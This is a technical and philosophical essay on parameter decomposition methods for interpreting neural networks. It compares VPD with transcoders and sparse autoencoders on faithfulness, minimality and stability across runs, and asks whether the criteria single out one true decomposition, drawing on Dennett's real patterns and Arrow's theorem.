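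Bushnaq and colleagues infer that transcoders trained together learn to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of learning what each MLP does. They regard VPD's higher loss in some tests as an expected consequence of its faithfulness. They add that every combination of VPD's parts fits the original architecture, whereas a transcoder's wider layers can perform computations that the original could not.

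Part of the difference may arise because the transcoders were not trained on the kind of input on which they failed. Bushnaq and colleagues note that VPD's varied masks cover situations much like both four-layer arrangements. Training transcoders on a mixture of arrangements would show how much of VPD's stability comes from this variety and how much from using the model's own weights.

Keeping only the VPD subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 here, even though the cut-off applies only to the MLPs. In the earlier table, applying the same cut-off to all 24 matrices raises it by 0.23. Losses from the two tests therefore can't be compared directly.

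### Whether people can recognise the parts

A short description is of little use if nobody can tell what its parts do. Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to test whether the parts are recognisable. They showed a language model several passages that activate the same part and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick out the odd one. This is easy if the passages have something recognisable in common, while guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The intruder was taken from another part that is active about equally often, so the model couldn't identify it by frequency alone.

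VPD's scores improved greatly when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Its subcomponents then scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than those trained to preserve the final predictions. The researchers justify the cut-off by the negligible change in loss, from 2.94 to 2.95. This is a fair reason to disregard weak activations when interpreting a subcomponent. But the count of 205 subcomponents per position includes those with importances below 0.1, so the brevity and readability figures describe slightly different sets of subcomponents.

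The attention layers have no transcoder results to compare with, but they contain some of the clearest subcomponents. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the key matrix responds to the word "it", and one of the value matrix responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Attention heads weight earlier positions by comparing their keys with a query from the current position. In this layer, one query subcomponent is needed at 96.7% of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8%. Together they direct several heads towards recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query subcomponents one at a time, only ablating this one caused a large drop in attention to recent tokens.

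Subcomponents like these do not reduce the number of parts used per input. VPD's frequency penalty is also largest for them, yet training did not split them into narrower pieces, presumably because those pieces would have interfered with one another.

### Measured feature splitting

If a method keeps dividing its parts as its dictionary grows, the parts it finds depend on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. To test for this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once in a million tokens. The loss and the number of active subcomponents per position also stayed roughly the same across runs. By contrast, when they increased the transcoder dictionary from about 4,000 to 32,000 entries, the number in use rose almost in proportion.

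A larger dictionary could also use more entries because it finds features that the smaller one missed. To separate the two cases, two parts were counted as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the entries in the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one, compared with only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run when matched against the largest run.

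The second result is weaker than it looks, because a part with no match also counts as unsplit. VPD runs that differ only in their random starting point agree loosely, with an average best cosine of about 0.48 for output directions, which is below the cut-off. The low rate of double matches could therefore partly reflect a low rate of matches of any kind. The steady count of subcomponents in use doesn't have this weakness, and is good evidence that spare capacity alone doesn't cause VPD to split its parts, at least on this model.

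### A test by another group

VPD's developers made all the comparisons with transcoders described so far. An outside test was much less favourable to VPD. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models (GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B) and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

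ASPD pairs each rank-one piece of the matrix with one entry of a sparse dictionary of activations, and the entry switches the piece on or off. Training requires the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. It doesn't require all the pieces to sum to the matrix, or the output to stay the same when any combination of inactive pieces is included. Cao and colleagues also treated an ordinary transcoder as a set of rank-one pieces, and added each of those two requirements to it. The table gives the share of intruders that a language model identified, where guessing would give 0.20.

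| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, ignoring importances up to 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Transcoder, pieces pulled towards the weights | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Transcoder, with random ablations | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were hardly more recognisable than expected by chance, even with the cut-off that had helped it before. They were also repetitive. On Gemma, the sets of tokens that activated two different pieces overlapped by 44% on average, compared with 3% for ASPD. Cao and colleagues also deleted the pieces that seemed to contribute most to a chosen feature of the output. With VPD, this affected the chosen feature no more selectively than deleting pieces at random.

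These results may reflect the settings as much as the method. Cao and colleagues were proposing a competing method, and they gave VPD the same loss weights on all three models. They trained it on 2 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what Bushnaq and colleagues had used. They report that the importance penalty was often too weak or too strong, a problem VPD's developers would try to fix by tuning. But a version that adjusted the penalty automatically did no better. Cao and colleagues also tested VPD on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model at once. The test is evidence that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models, but it can't show that VPD would fail with careful tuning.

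The last two rows of the table are more relevant to the criteria. Both faithfulness requirements made the transcoder's pieces harder to recognise on every model. Removing the same requirements from a variant of VPD had mixed effects, so faithfulness and recognisability don't always conflict. Where they do, the requirements may be a mistake, or the more recognisable pieces may be clearer because they aren't pieces of the network. Intruder detection can't show which explanation is right because it never checks a piece against the weights. Cao and colleagues still believe that the ablation requirement provides something important, and they leave adapting it to ASPD for future work.

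### What a trade-off curve can decide

Any method can lower its loss by using more active parts, so each method has a curve of loss against the number of active parts. If one method's curve lies below another's everywhere, the method with the lower curve is better for anyone who cares only about these two quantities. In the first comparison, the usual transcoders had the higher curve everywhere. This result applies to the versions tested, and a transcoder trained on more text might have a lower curve.

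Both decompositions must also describe the same behaviour. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same four-layer model for CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. Their decomposition needed about 90 active subcomponents per position, compared with 205 for the full VPD decomposition, and reached a lower error under adversarial masks with about 7% of the compute. But its parts are meant to explain only CSS. Running the model with those parts alone made its predictions collapse in every other language.

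When the objectives were the same, neither method was always better. Transcoders had the lower loss under the arrangement they had been trained for and a far higher loss under others. Which result matters more depends on how the parts will be used. A transcoder that fails when errors build up is acceptable for inspecting one layer of an otherwise intact model, but not for combining accounts of all four layers.

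A curve also doesn't show which of its points to prefer. A single VPD decomposition provides several points, since raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.5 leaves fewer active parts and increases the loss from 2.94 to 3.02. During training, the penalty coefficients determine where on the curve the method ends up. A typical use of a subcomponent adds about 5.7 units to VPD's two penalties, and each unit adds 0.0002 to the total loss. Training therefore tends to keep a subcomponent at a position only if dropping it would raise the KL divergence, averaged over random and adversarial masks, by more than about 0.001. Bushnaq and colleagues set that threshold when they chose the coefficients. With half the threshold, training would probably keep more parts and reproduce the model more closely, so neither decomposition would be worse than the other on both axes.

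## Whether the criteria single out one decomposition

A trade-off curve can leave a researcher with several decompositions, none of them worse than the others on every count. For the criteria to decide between such rivals, four claims would have to be true:

1. Researchers can measure how well a decomposition meets the criteria.
2. Essentially one decomposition scores best.
3. That decomposition stays best under any reasonable weighting of the criteria and any reasonable way of measuring them.
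4. The decomposition that scores best describes what the network does.

If the first three are true, careful researchers who apply the criteria to the same network will get the same parts. The next section covers the separate question of whether those parts would also be the network's own mechanisms.

### What a low loss guarantees

Mechanistic faithfulness is much harder to measure than parameter faithfulness, which anyone can easily check by subtracting the sum of the parts from the weights. Researchers can test only some of the infinitely many mixtures of unneeded parts, and the result depends heavily on how they search. For VPD's decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues report KL divergences from 0.24 under random masks to 40.2 under their longest adversarial search.

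Each of these figures is only a lower limit on the worst-case loss. A decomposition with a high loss fails the criterion, but one with a low loss may also fail, because the search may have missed a worse case. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random masks alone, an adversarial search could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

Minimality has a similar problem. Ideally, one would find, for each input, the smallest set of parts that passes the ablation test. With 9,972 subcomponents in use, there are $2^{9972}$ sets to consider, so VPD trains a network to predict which subcomponents matter. The average of 205 active subcomponents per position counts those the network did not mark as fully removable, and a better predictor might find a smaller set.

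The training penalty also only approximates a count of active parts. It raises each importance to a power $p$, which VPD lowers from 2 to 0.4 during training, because high powers are easier to optimise and low powers are closer to counting. For a part with an importance of 0.01, a count would add 1, but the penalty adds only 0.0001 at $p=2$ and about 0.16 at $p=0.4$.

Simplicity has no agreed measure, so researchers use rank and frequency of use as proxies. Even with perfect measures, training can stop at a mediocre solution, so the decomposition that scores best is only the best of those found so far. The losses are good enough for rejecting a bad decomposition and for comparing two candidates under the same search, but not for showing that a decomposition is the best possible.

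### Differences that do not matter

Two decompositions can look different on paper and still be the same. A rank-one piece $uv^\top$ doesn't change if someone doubles $u$ and halves $v$, or reverses the sign of both:

$$(2u)\left(\tfrac12 v\right)^\top=(-u)(-v)^\top=uv^\top .$$

Bushnaq and colleagues measure how strongly an input triggers a subcomponent by multiplying the input's dot product with $v$ by the length of $u$, which cancels out the arbitrary scale. The overall sign remains arbitrary, but a difference in sign between two inputs is meaningful, as the subcomponents with two jobs showed.

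The order of the parts doesn't matter either, and neither does how someone cuts up a component of higher rank, as long as the component counts as a single part. These ambiguities are harmless because they leave every part unchanged as a matrix.

It is less clear when two decompositions with different matrices give the same explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, observe that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They study how to determine whether two models share an interpretation. Comparing two decompositions of a single model raises a similar question.

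### Ties in the identity matrix

A real tie occurs when decompositions with different parts score equally well. The 2 by 2 identity matrix has such a tie if its inputs are spread evenly over all directions. For any two directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ that aren't parallel, every input equals $a u_1+b u_2$ for exactly one pair of numbers $a$ and $b$. The first part can return $a u_1$ and the second $b u_2$, so the parts depend on which directions are chosen.

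Both parts have rank one, and they sum to the identity. An input needs only one part if it lies exactly along $u_1$ or $u_2$, which almost never happens here, so inputs need two parts on average. This is true for every choice of directions, so counting parts and ranks gives no reason to prefer any one of the infinitely many such splits.

Grouping resolves this tie. APD's description-length formula favours leaving the matrix whole, as it does with the identity matrix in the pentagon network, so the choice of how to split it no longer matters.

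But grouping doesn't resolve every tie. Suppose the inputs lie on $L$ lines through the origin, with each line equally common. A split can match two of these lines. Inputs on those two need one part and all the others need both, so the average is $2-2/L$ parts per input, whichever two lines the split matches. With $\alpha$ at 8 bits, each active part takes 9 bits.

| Lines the inputs lie on | Best two-part split, in bits | Whole matrix, in bits | Decompositions tied for shortest |
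|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 16 | 6 |
| 8 | 15.75 | 16 | 28 |
| 16 | 16.9 | 16 | 1 (the whole matrix) |
| All directions | 18 | 16 | 1 (the whole matrix) |

With four or eight lines, splitting the matrix is better than leaving it whole, but several splits are equally good. VPD's frequency penalty doesn't distinguish between them, because each part is needed equally often across the inputs in all of these splits.

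The tied splits also disagree about what happens when someone edits the network. Let the four lines be the two axes and the two diagonals, and consider two of the six splits:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In both decompositions, the first part alone handles inputs on the horizontal axis. Deleting that part from the first decomposition turns the diagonal input (2, 2) into (0, 2), while deleting it from the second leaves (2, 2) unchanged. Someone who wanted to remove the network's handling of horizontal inputs would therefore get different results from the two decompositions, even though their scores are identical.

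This example depends on symmetry. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves the four lines onto one another and turns the axis split into the diagonal split, so any measure that ignores rotation must give the two splits the same score. Real networks have less symmetry, because functions such as the ReLU act on each neuron separately, which makes some directions special. Sharkey told Filan that networks seem to have some tendency to align with their neurons, and that APD should recover the preferred directions where they exist, although nothing in its objective explicitly favours them.

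Nonlinear functions can also create ties of their own. Suppose two parts each pass on the number 1, and the network then computes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p-q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the amounts that remain after ablation. The result is 1 as long as $p+q$ is at least 1. Either part can therefore be removed, wholly or partly, if the other stays intact, and a researcher can mark either one as needed and the other as idle.

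Giving each part an importance of ½ also passes the test, because the masks then never fall below ½. The importance penalty for this even division is $2\times(\tfrac12)^p$, compared with 1 for choosing a single part. The even division's penalty is lower at $p=2$, where it is 0.5, but higher at $p=0.4$, where it is about 1.52. VPD's schedule would therefore favour the even division early in training and a single part by the end. The criteria don't determine which part that should be, so the choice could depend on small accidents of training.

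### Runs from different random starts

If one decomposition scored clearly best and training could find it, repeated runs would return the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with five VPD runs that differed only in their random starting point, and with five runs of each of several kinds of transcoder. For each part in one run, they found the part in another run with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. Identical sets of parts would score 1.

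| What they compared across runs | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD, output directions $u$ | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading directions $v$ | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD, pieces grouped into components | 0.32 |
| VPD, whole rank-one pieces before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
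| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |

The figure for whole pieces is lower than those for single directions because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their $u$ vectors and between their $v$ vectors. The whole-piece figure is the most relevant here, since a piece of the weights consists of both directions together. It is 0.28, far above the level before training, so the runs have something in common, but a typical piece has no close counterpart in another run.

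An average of 0.28 could mean that about 27% of the pieces matched perfectly and the rest were no more similar than before training, or that every piece had a mediocre match. The first case would suggest a stable core of pieces that researchers could trust more than the rest.

The runs might disagree because they found tied solutions, because training stopped at different imperfect ones, or because they found the same components of higher rank and cut them up differently. The last explanation would be harmless. If it were right, grouping the pieces should bring the runs together, but grouping raises the average only from 0.28 to 0.32. This is weak evidence against the harmless explanation, since Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the grouping carefully. Separating ties from imperfect training would require comparing how well the different runs score.

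Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders trained in the usual way agree much better across runs than VPD does. Transcoders trained to preserve the final predictions, as VPD is, agree no better than VPD. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the training objective, since reproducing the activations at every layer constrains the transcoders far more than reproducing the final output does. Agreement across runs also doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct. Singular value decomposition returns the same parts every time, unless some singular values are equal, but this follows from its definition and is no evidence that its parts are mechanisms.

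Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They find the idea of a single correct decomposition appealing, but think it quite possible that there is "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all mechanistically faithful. They reason that neural networks seem to learn well partly because so many different solutions are good. But this argument concerns the many weight settings that would perform a task, whereas a decomposition starts from one setting that training has already fixed. Many good networks could exist even if each had only one good decomposition. The argument is stronger if the abundance of solutions also leaves redundant mechanisms inside each network, as in the example with two interchangeable parts.

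Sparse autoencoders have similar problems. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders trained from different random starts on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Each had about 131,000 entries, and different runs shared only about 30% of them. They concluded that the entries are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a definitive list of the features the model uses.

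Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to test whether its entries could be canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. Adding certain entries from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the smaller one's performance, so the smaller one's list had been incomplete. Entries in the larger autoencoders could often be broken down too. For example, an entry for Einstein was a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

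Findings like these are part of the case for working with weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* cites the lack of a canonical way to divide a model as one reason to look for mechanisms in the weights. With VPD, the number of subcomponents in use barely changes when researchers supply more of them, but it is still uncertain whether runs from different random starts find the same ones.

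### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

If a network is small enough, researchers can check every candidate explanation instead of relying on training to find the best one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute simple logical functions, such as XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible input pairs, so they could test each candidate on all of them.

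One way to explain a network is to find a circuit that reproduces its behaviour and then work out what the circuit's neurons compute. For a single XOR network, this method found 85 circuits that made no errors. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, giving roughly 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if any output above 0 counts as "true", and AND if only 2 does. This choice affects how we must interpret the neurons that come after it.

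The other approach starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for groups of neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, researchers change the neurons' activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues found 159 minimal mappings that passed this test perfectly. They also found that preferring the sparsest explanation doesn't single one out either. A later paper, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, studies the conditions for functionally equivalent circuits.

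The count of 85 circuits does not carry over to parameter decomposition. A circuit only has to work when everything outside it is missing, so many of the 85 might fail the stricter ablation test for parameter components, and the requirement that parts sum to the weights would exclude further candidates. Testing on four inputs also leaves many candidates that testing on billions of positions of text might exclude. But some of the 85 may exist because the network can do the task in more than one way, and the stricter test wouldn't necessarily exclude those, as the two interchangeable parts show.

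The finding about interpretations is more relevant to decomposing weights. The criteria for parameter decomposition select parts but don't determine what each part computes, so a researcher still has to decide which of a subcomponent's responses are meaningful and how to describe them. Even a unique decomposition could have several interpretations. Méloux and colleagues question whether uniqueness is necessary, since an explanation that supports accurate predictions and successful interventions might be good enough.

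### How the weighting chooses a winner

Vigouroux and Sharkey present the criteria as four requirements that a decomposition must satisfy, counting the two senses of faithfulness separately. But when a loss function combines the criteria, a decomposition can make up for a poor score on one with a good score on another. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore had to quantify how much they cared about each criterion.

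Suppose one decomposition has a reconstruction error of 0.20 with 200 active parts per input, and another has an error of 0.30 with 150. If each active part adds $\beta$ to the loss, the totals are

$$0.20+200\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.30+150\beta .$$

The first total is lower than the second when $\beta$ is below 0.002 and higher when $\beta$ is above it. The choice of $\beta$ affects which decomposition has the lower total unless one is at least as good as the other on both counts.

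In VPD, the weight on importance is one of the settings that most affect the result. As with SPD, researchers can recognise and reject extreme values. Bushnaq and colleagues also advise keeping the number of active subcomponents well below the rank of the original matrices, so that the decomposition is a useful simplification. These constraints still leave a range of acceptable values. Applying VPD to a new model usually means adjusting six settings, of which the weight on importance and the two learning rates need the most tuning.

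Filan suggested to Sharkey that description length should make such choices unnecessary. Statisticians can use it to decide how many terms a curve needs. Filan proposed converting the squared error to bits by treating it as a probability, and choosing the precision of the weights by testing how much rounding them harms the network.

Sharkey agreed that there was room for improvement, but thought one would still have to fix some quantities first. One can ask how few parts are enough for a given error and level of simplicity. He expected the outcome to be a Pareto frontier, a set of decompositions that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. He wasn't sure there would be a single best one.

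Researchers can also choose how to measure the criteria. Sharkey told Filan that he wasn't committed to gradient attributions or to summing ranks over layers. He sees the fundamental idea as splitting the parameters into directions in parameter space. These choices have already affected the decomposition, since changing $k$ altered APD's components and changing $\alpha$ alters which parts merge.

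A more realistic standard is therefore that one decomposition should be best over a wide range of weightings, not all of them. In the identity example with inputs on $L$ lines, splitting the matrix is best whenever $\alpha$ is above $L-1$ bits. This threshold rises from 1 bit with two lines to 7 bits with eight, because the data separate the parts much less clearly. The width of the range gives some indication of how much the result depends on the data and how much on the researcher's choice of $\alpha$.

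### One structure at several resolutions

A defender of the criteria can reply that coarse and fine decompositions can be compatible. Different weightings of the criteria might yield descriptions of the same structure in more or less detail, just as a large-scale map shows more towns than a small-scale one but puts the towns they share in the same places.

Suppose a decomposition has 1,024 rank-one parts. Parts A and B are equally common and coincide in 80% of their uses. Parts C and D are also equally common and coincide in 55% of theirs. With $\alpha$ at 45 bits, all four stay separate. At 8 bits A and B merge, and at 5 bits C and D merge too. These descriptions don't contradict each other, because each coarser one just combines parts of the finer one before it.

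Bushnaq and colleagues similarly suggest training a function to decide which subcomponents an input needs. VPD mostly classifies subcomponents as needed or not, although their effects on the output vary by degree. The function would instead predict a cut-off for each subcomponent on each input, according to how much accuracy someone is willing to give up for a shorter description. A strict setting would keep only the most important subcomponents, and looser settings would add others until the model performed as well as the original. A single decomposition would then cover all of these settings. VPD's fractional importances already allow this to some extent, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not train them for this purpose.

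Such a function would be useful, but it couldn't show that the reply is correct. With a fixed set of parts, a stricter cut-off always keeps a subset of what a looser one keeps, whether or not the parts reflect any structure in the network. VPD's grouping method has the same limitation because it builds larger groups by merging smaller ones, so every fine group lies within a coarse one.

A real test would train separate decompositions under different penalties and check whether the parts in the coarser ones are sums of parts in the finer ones. This relation can fail for the identity matrix. When the inputs lie on four lines, the axis split and the diagonal split are equally good, but neither can be obtained by combining parts of the other. They agree only at the coarsest level, where both merge into the whole matrix. If $\alpha$ is below 3 bits, the criteria select only the whole matrix, so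 they can single out one decomposition at one resolution and allow several at another.

For language models, this test is hard to interpret because decompositions also vary with the random start. Even when VPD runs have identical settings, the average cosine similarity between a piece from one run and its best match in another is only 0.28. If runs with different penalties failed to fit together, the penalties might not be the cause. Researchers would first have to make repeated runs agree, or find out which of their differences are harmless.

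## Whether the criteria describe the network or the analyst's preferences

If repeated runs of VPD returned the same parts, and no reasonable change to the loss altered them, researchers would agree on a decomposition, but perhaps only because they all prefer short explanations. A realist would say that the best-scoring parts are mechanisms the network has regardless of who studies it. A conventionalist would say that the parts suit one way of describing networks, and that another way might work equally well. A pragmatist would set this dispute aside and judge the parts by what people can do with them.

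### The case for real mechanisms

Braun and colleagues use each criterion to argue that the parts are mechanisms. Parts that add up to the weights reflect the network's own parameters and computations. If each input needs only a few parts, the parts must be specialised and play distinct roles. If the parts are also simple, they should be basic units rather than combinations. They object that a neuron-by-neuron description, though accurate, "fails to carve the network at its joints". This objection assumes that the network has natural divisions, though elsewhere they add the condition "if such mechanisms exist".

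Bushnaq and colleagues call parts that meet all the criteria strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, though they note in a footnote that this assumes networks beyond toy size have such mechanisms. They also argue that, because the parts always fit the original architecture, researchers don't have to guess the form of the computation in advance, as they would with a transcoder.

This argument implies limits on what an analyst can invent in a decomposition, but it doesn't show that any one decomposition belongs to the network itself. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the components as "just a different set of coordinates" for the same parameters. Like grids on a map, sets of coordinates can be more or less convenient for a given purpose, but none is truer than another.

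Sharkey told Filan that he hadn't made up his mind. He began with a toy network whose designer has a decomposition in mind. If someone offers an equivalent description with more parts, or more complex ones, it is still an explanation, though the designer will call it a worse one. Sharkey concluded that even a designed network may have no ground truth in the strict sense. For other networks, he said, people can debate whether there is a ground truth, but the kind of explanation "we most prefer" is the shortest and simplest.

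### Patterns that allow compression

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends a position between realism and conventionalism on whether beliefs are real. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but people take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. He contrasts it with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless. Most of the infinitely many ways to split a weight matrix resemble the sock centre, since they are exact but nobody has a reason to care about them.

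Dennett's test for a real pattern is compression. He prints a frame of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black squares, and then adds random noise. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but one can instead describe the squares and list the dots that the noise has changed. The figures below assume that describing the squares takes 100 bits and listing each changed dot takes 10.

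| Share of dots that are wrong | Dot by dot | Squares and a list of wrong dots | Squares and an efficient code for the wrong dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 190 | 173 |
| 25% | 900 | 2,350 | 830 |
| 50% | 900 | 4,600 | 1,000 |

At 25% noise, the list is much longer than the original data, but a better code still saves 70 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if *some* description is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can find it. The squares are therefore real at 25% noise, even for someone who only knows how to make lists, but at 50% the noise has destroyed them.

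VPD's decomposition passes a test of this kind. An average position in a text needs 205 subcomponents, which contain at most 787,200 numbers, or less than 3% of the 28 million in the matrices. The model predicts somewhat worse with only those subcomponents, so the copy is inexact. Dennett allows for this, noting that people often want to transmit only the pattern that matters to them and don't care which dots the noise changed.

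The saving disappears when the task is to describe the weights themselves. The 9,972 subcomponents in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to attention matrices, so they take up about as much space as the matrices they replace. The compressible pattern is in how the network uses its weights on ordinary text.

This supports realism about many decompositions at once. Dennett expects several possible descriptions of the patterns in a frame, some shorter than others, and says that any description shorter than the dot-by-dot version describes a real pattern. Five VPD runs that find different parts could therefore all describe real patterns, and so could a transcoder. We can use his test to reject a decomposition that doesn't shorten the description, but not to choose between two that do.

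McAllister attributes a second criterion to Dennett, projectability, which requires a real pattern to hold in cases nobody has examined. This rules out a lookup table of the training data, but several different decompositions could all meet it if they work on new text.

### Simplicity depends on the language

If the length of a description decides what is real, much depends on the language used. In a footnote, Dennett considers a code that gives each of his six frames a one-letter name, so that one can send "F" instead of 900 bits. He replies that a code must be part of a general system. There are $2^{900}$ possible frames, so a system that names them all needs 900-bit names.

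This excludes codes made for a handful of cases, but many general codes remain. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of the difficulty when he defined "grue" as applying to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before it. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. An English speaker finds "all emeralds are green" simpler than "all emeralds are grue", because "grue" needs a definition that mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before that date and bleen otherwise, so they would find the grue hypothesis simpler. Goodman answered that people should prefer the words they have relied on in past predictions, which makes the preference depend partly on the history of a language.

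The parameter decomposition criteria avoid some of this dependence. Rotating the coordinates of a layer's input changes every number in a weight matrix but not its rank, so a researcher can't make a part simpler merely by choosing new axes. Other changes of vocabulary can make it simpler. For example, a researcher could describe the 2 by 2 identity matrix, with inputs on the two axes, using APD's description-length formula with $\alpha$ set to 8 bits per rank. The researcher could then add one word to the code, so that a first bit of 0 means "the identity matrix" and a first bit of 1 means that a description in APD's code follows.

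| Decomposition | APD's code | Code with a word for the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Two axis projections | 9 bits | 10 bits |
| The matrix left whole | 16 bits | 1 bit |

The new code is just as general as the old one and never takes more than one extra bit, but it reverses the choice. The added word isn't strange, since mathematicians already use it.

The usual reply comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. (Martínez and a colleague later used a version of this measure to refine Dennett's test.) The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a limit. Any general-purpose language can run programs from another if it first receives an interpreter, which is a program that translates them. If interpreters between languages $U$ and $V$ take at most $c$ bits in either direction,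 then for every object $x$

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c .$$

This is the invariance theorem. The constant $c$ doesn't depend on $x$, but it can be larger than the differences a researcher cares about. If $c$ is 1,000 bits and two rival descriptions take 5,000 and 5,200 bits in $U$, then in $V$ the first could take up to 6,000 and the second as few as 4,200, so their order could reverse. Only a gap of more than $2c$, here 2,000 bits, guarantees the same order in both languages.

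A realist can answer that the gap grows with the data while the constant stays fixed. VPD's training covered 13 billion text positions. A decomposition that saved one bit at each position would save 13 billion bits in total, far more than the number of bits needed to write any ordinary interpreter.

That answer works for Kolmogorov complexity, but APD and VPD don't measure it. Their formulas have no way to define new words, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Also, $\alpha$ enters the total at every position, not just once. In the identity example, the axis split takes $1+\alpha$ bits per input and the whole matrix takes $2\alpha$. If one researcher sets $\alpha$ to 8, splitting the matrix saves 7 bits per input. If another sets it to 0.5, leaving the matrix whole saves half a bit per input, so their disagreement grows with more data.

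A strict measure of message length would not make the criteria independent of the analyst's preferences either. Someone who receives the network's weights once can calculate its output for every input, so splitting the weights doesn't shorten the message. Splitting helps only when a reader wants to inspect the machinery behind a single input without reading the whole network. Bushnaq and colleagues had such a reader in mind when they explained $\alpha$. The reason for having separate parts therefore comes from what people want to read.

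Once that purpose is fixed, though, some comparisons depend only on the network and its data. For inputs on the axes, the diagonal split takes $2+2\alpha$ bits, twice as many as the axis split for any $\alpha$, so no weighting in APD's formula can make the diagonal split the better description of that matrix on those inputs.

### Shared criteria and different weights

Scientists also have to weigh criteria when they choose between theories. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) examines an argument that Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, made in 1977. Kuhn listed five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that these don't determine the choice, because they are ambiguous and because scientists can weigh them differently without being irrational.

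Kuhn illustrated the ambiguity of simplicity by comparing Copernicus's theory with Ptolemy's. Copernicus's used more economical mathematics, but predicting the planets' positions took the same amount of calculation with either theory. Okasha points out that one can always remove such an ambiguity by splitting the criterion in two, but this adds another weight to choose. VPD's developers split simplicity in much the same way, by limiting the rank of each subcomponent and adding a penalty on frequent use, which needed its own coefficient.

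Kuhn's claim was that there are too many acceptable rules for choosing a theory, and no neutral way to pick one of them. Okasha asks whether there might be no acceptable rule at all. He treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, and then turns to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Applied to decompositions, Arrow's four conditions are as follows:

- The rule gives an overall ranking, whatever order each criterion puts the decompositions in.
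- If every criterion ranks decomposition A above decomposition B, so does the rule.
- How the rule ranks A against B depends only on how the criteria rank those two, and not on where they place a third.
- No single criterion always gets its way.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule based on rankings alone can meet all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, fails when three decompositions have these scores, where lower is better in every column.

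| Decomposition | Reconstruction error | Active parts per input | Average rank of a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 300 | 2 |
| B | 0.20 | 100 | 3 |
| C | 0.30 | 200 | 1 |

Decomposition A beats B on error and rank, B beats C on error and number of parts, and C beats A on number of parts and rank. Each loses to another by two criteria to one, so majority voting across the criteria gives no overall ranking.

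Okasha borrows a way around Arrow's theorem from the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow's voters only rank the options, without indicating how much better one is than another. If the criteria supply numbers on a common scale, a rule can add them up and avoid the theorem. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* makes a related proposal, replacing the rankings with verdicts that mean the same thing for every criterion.

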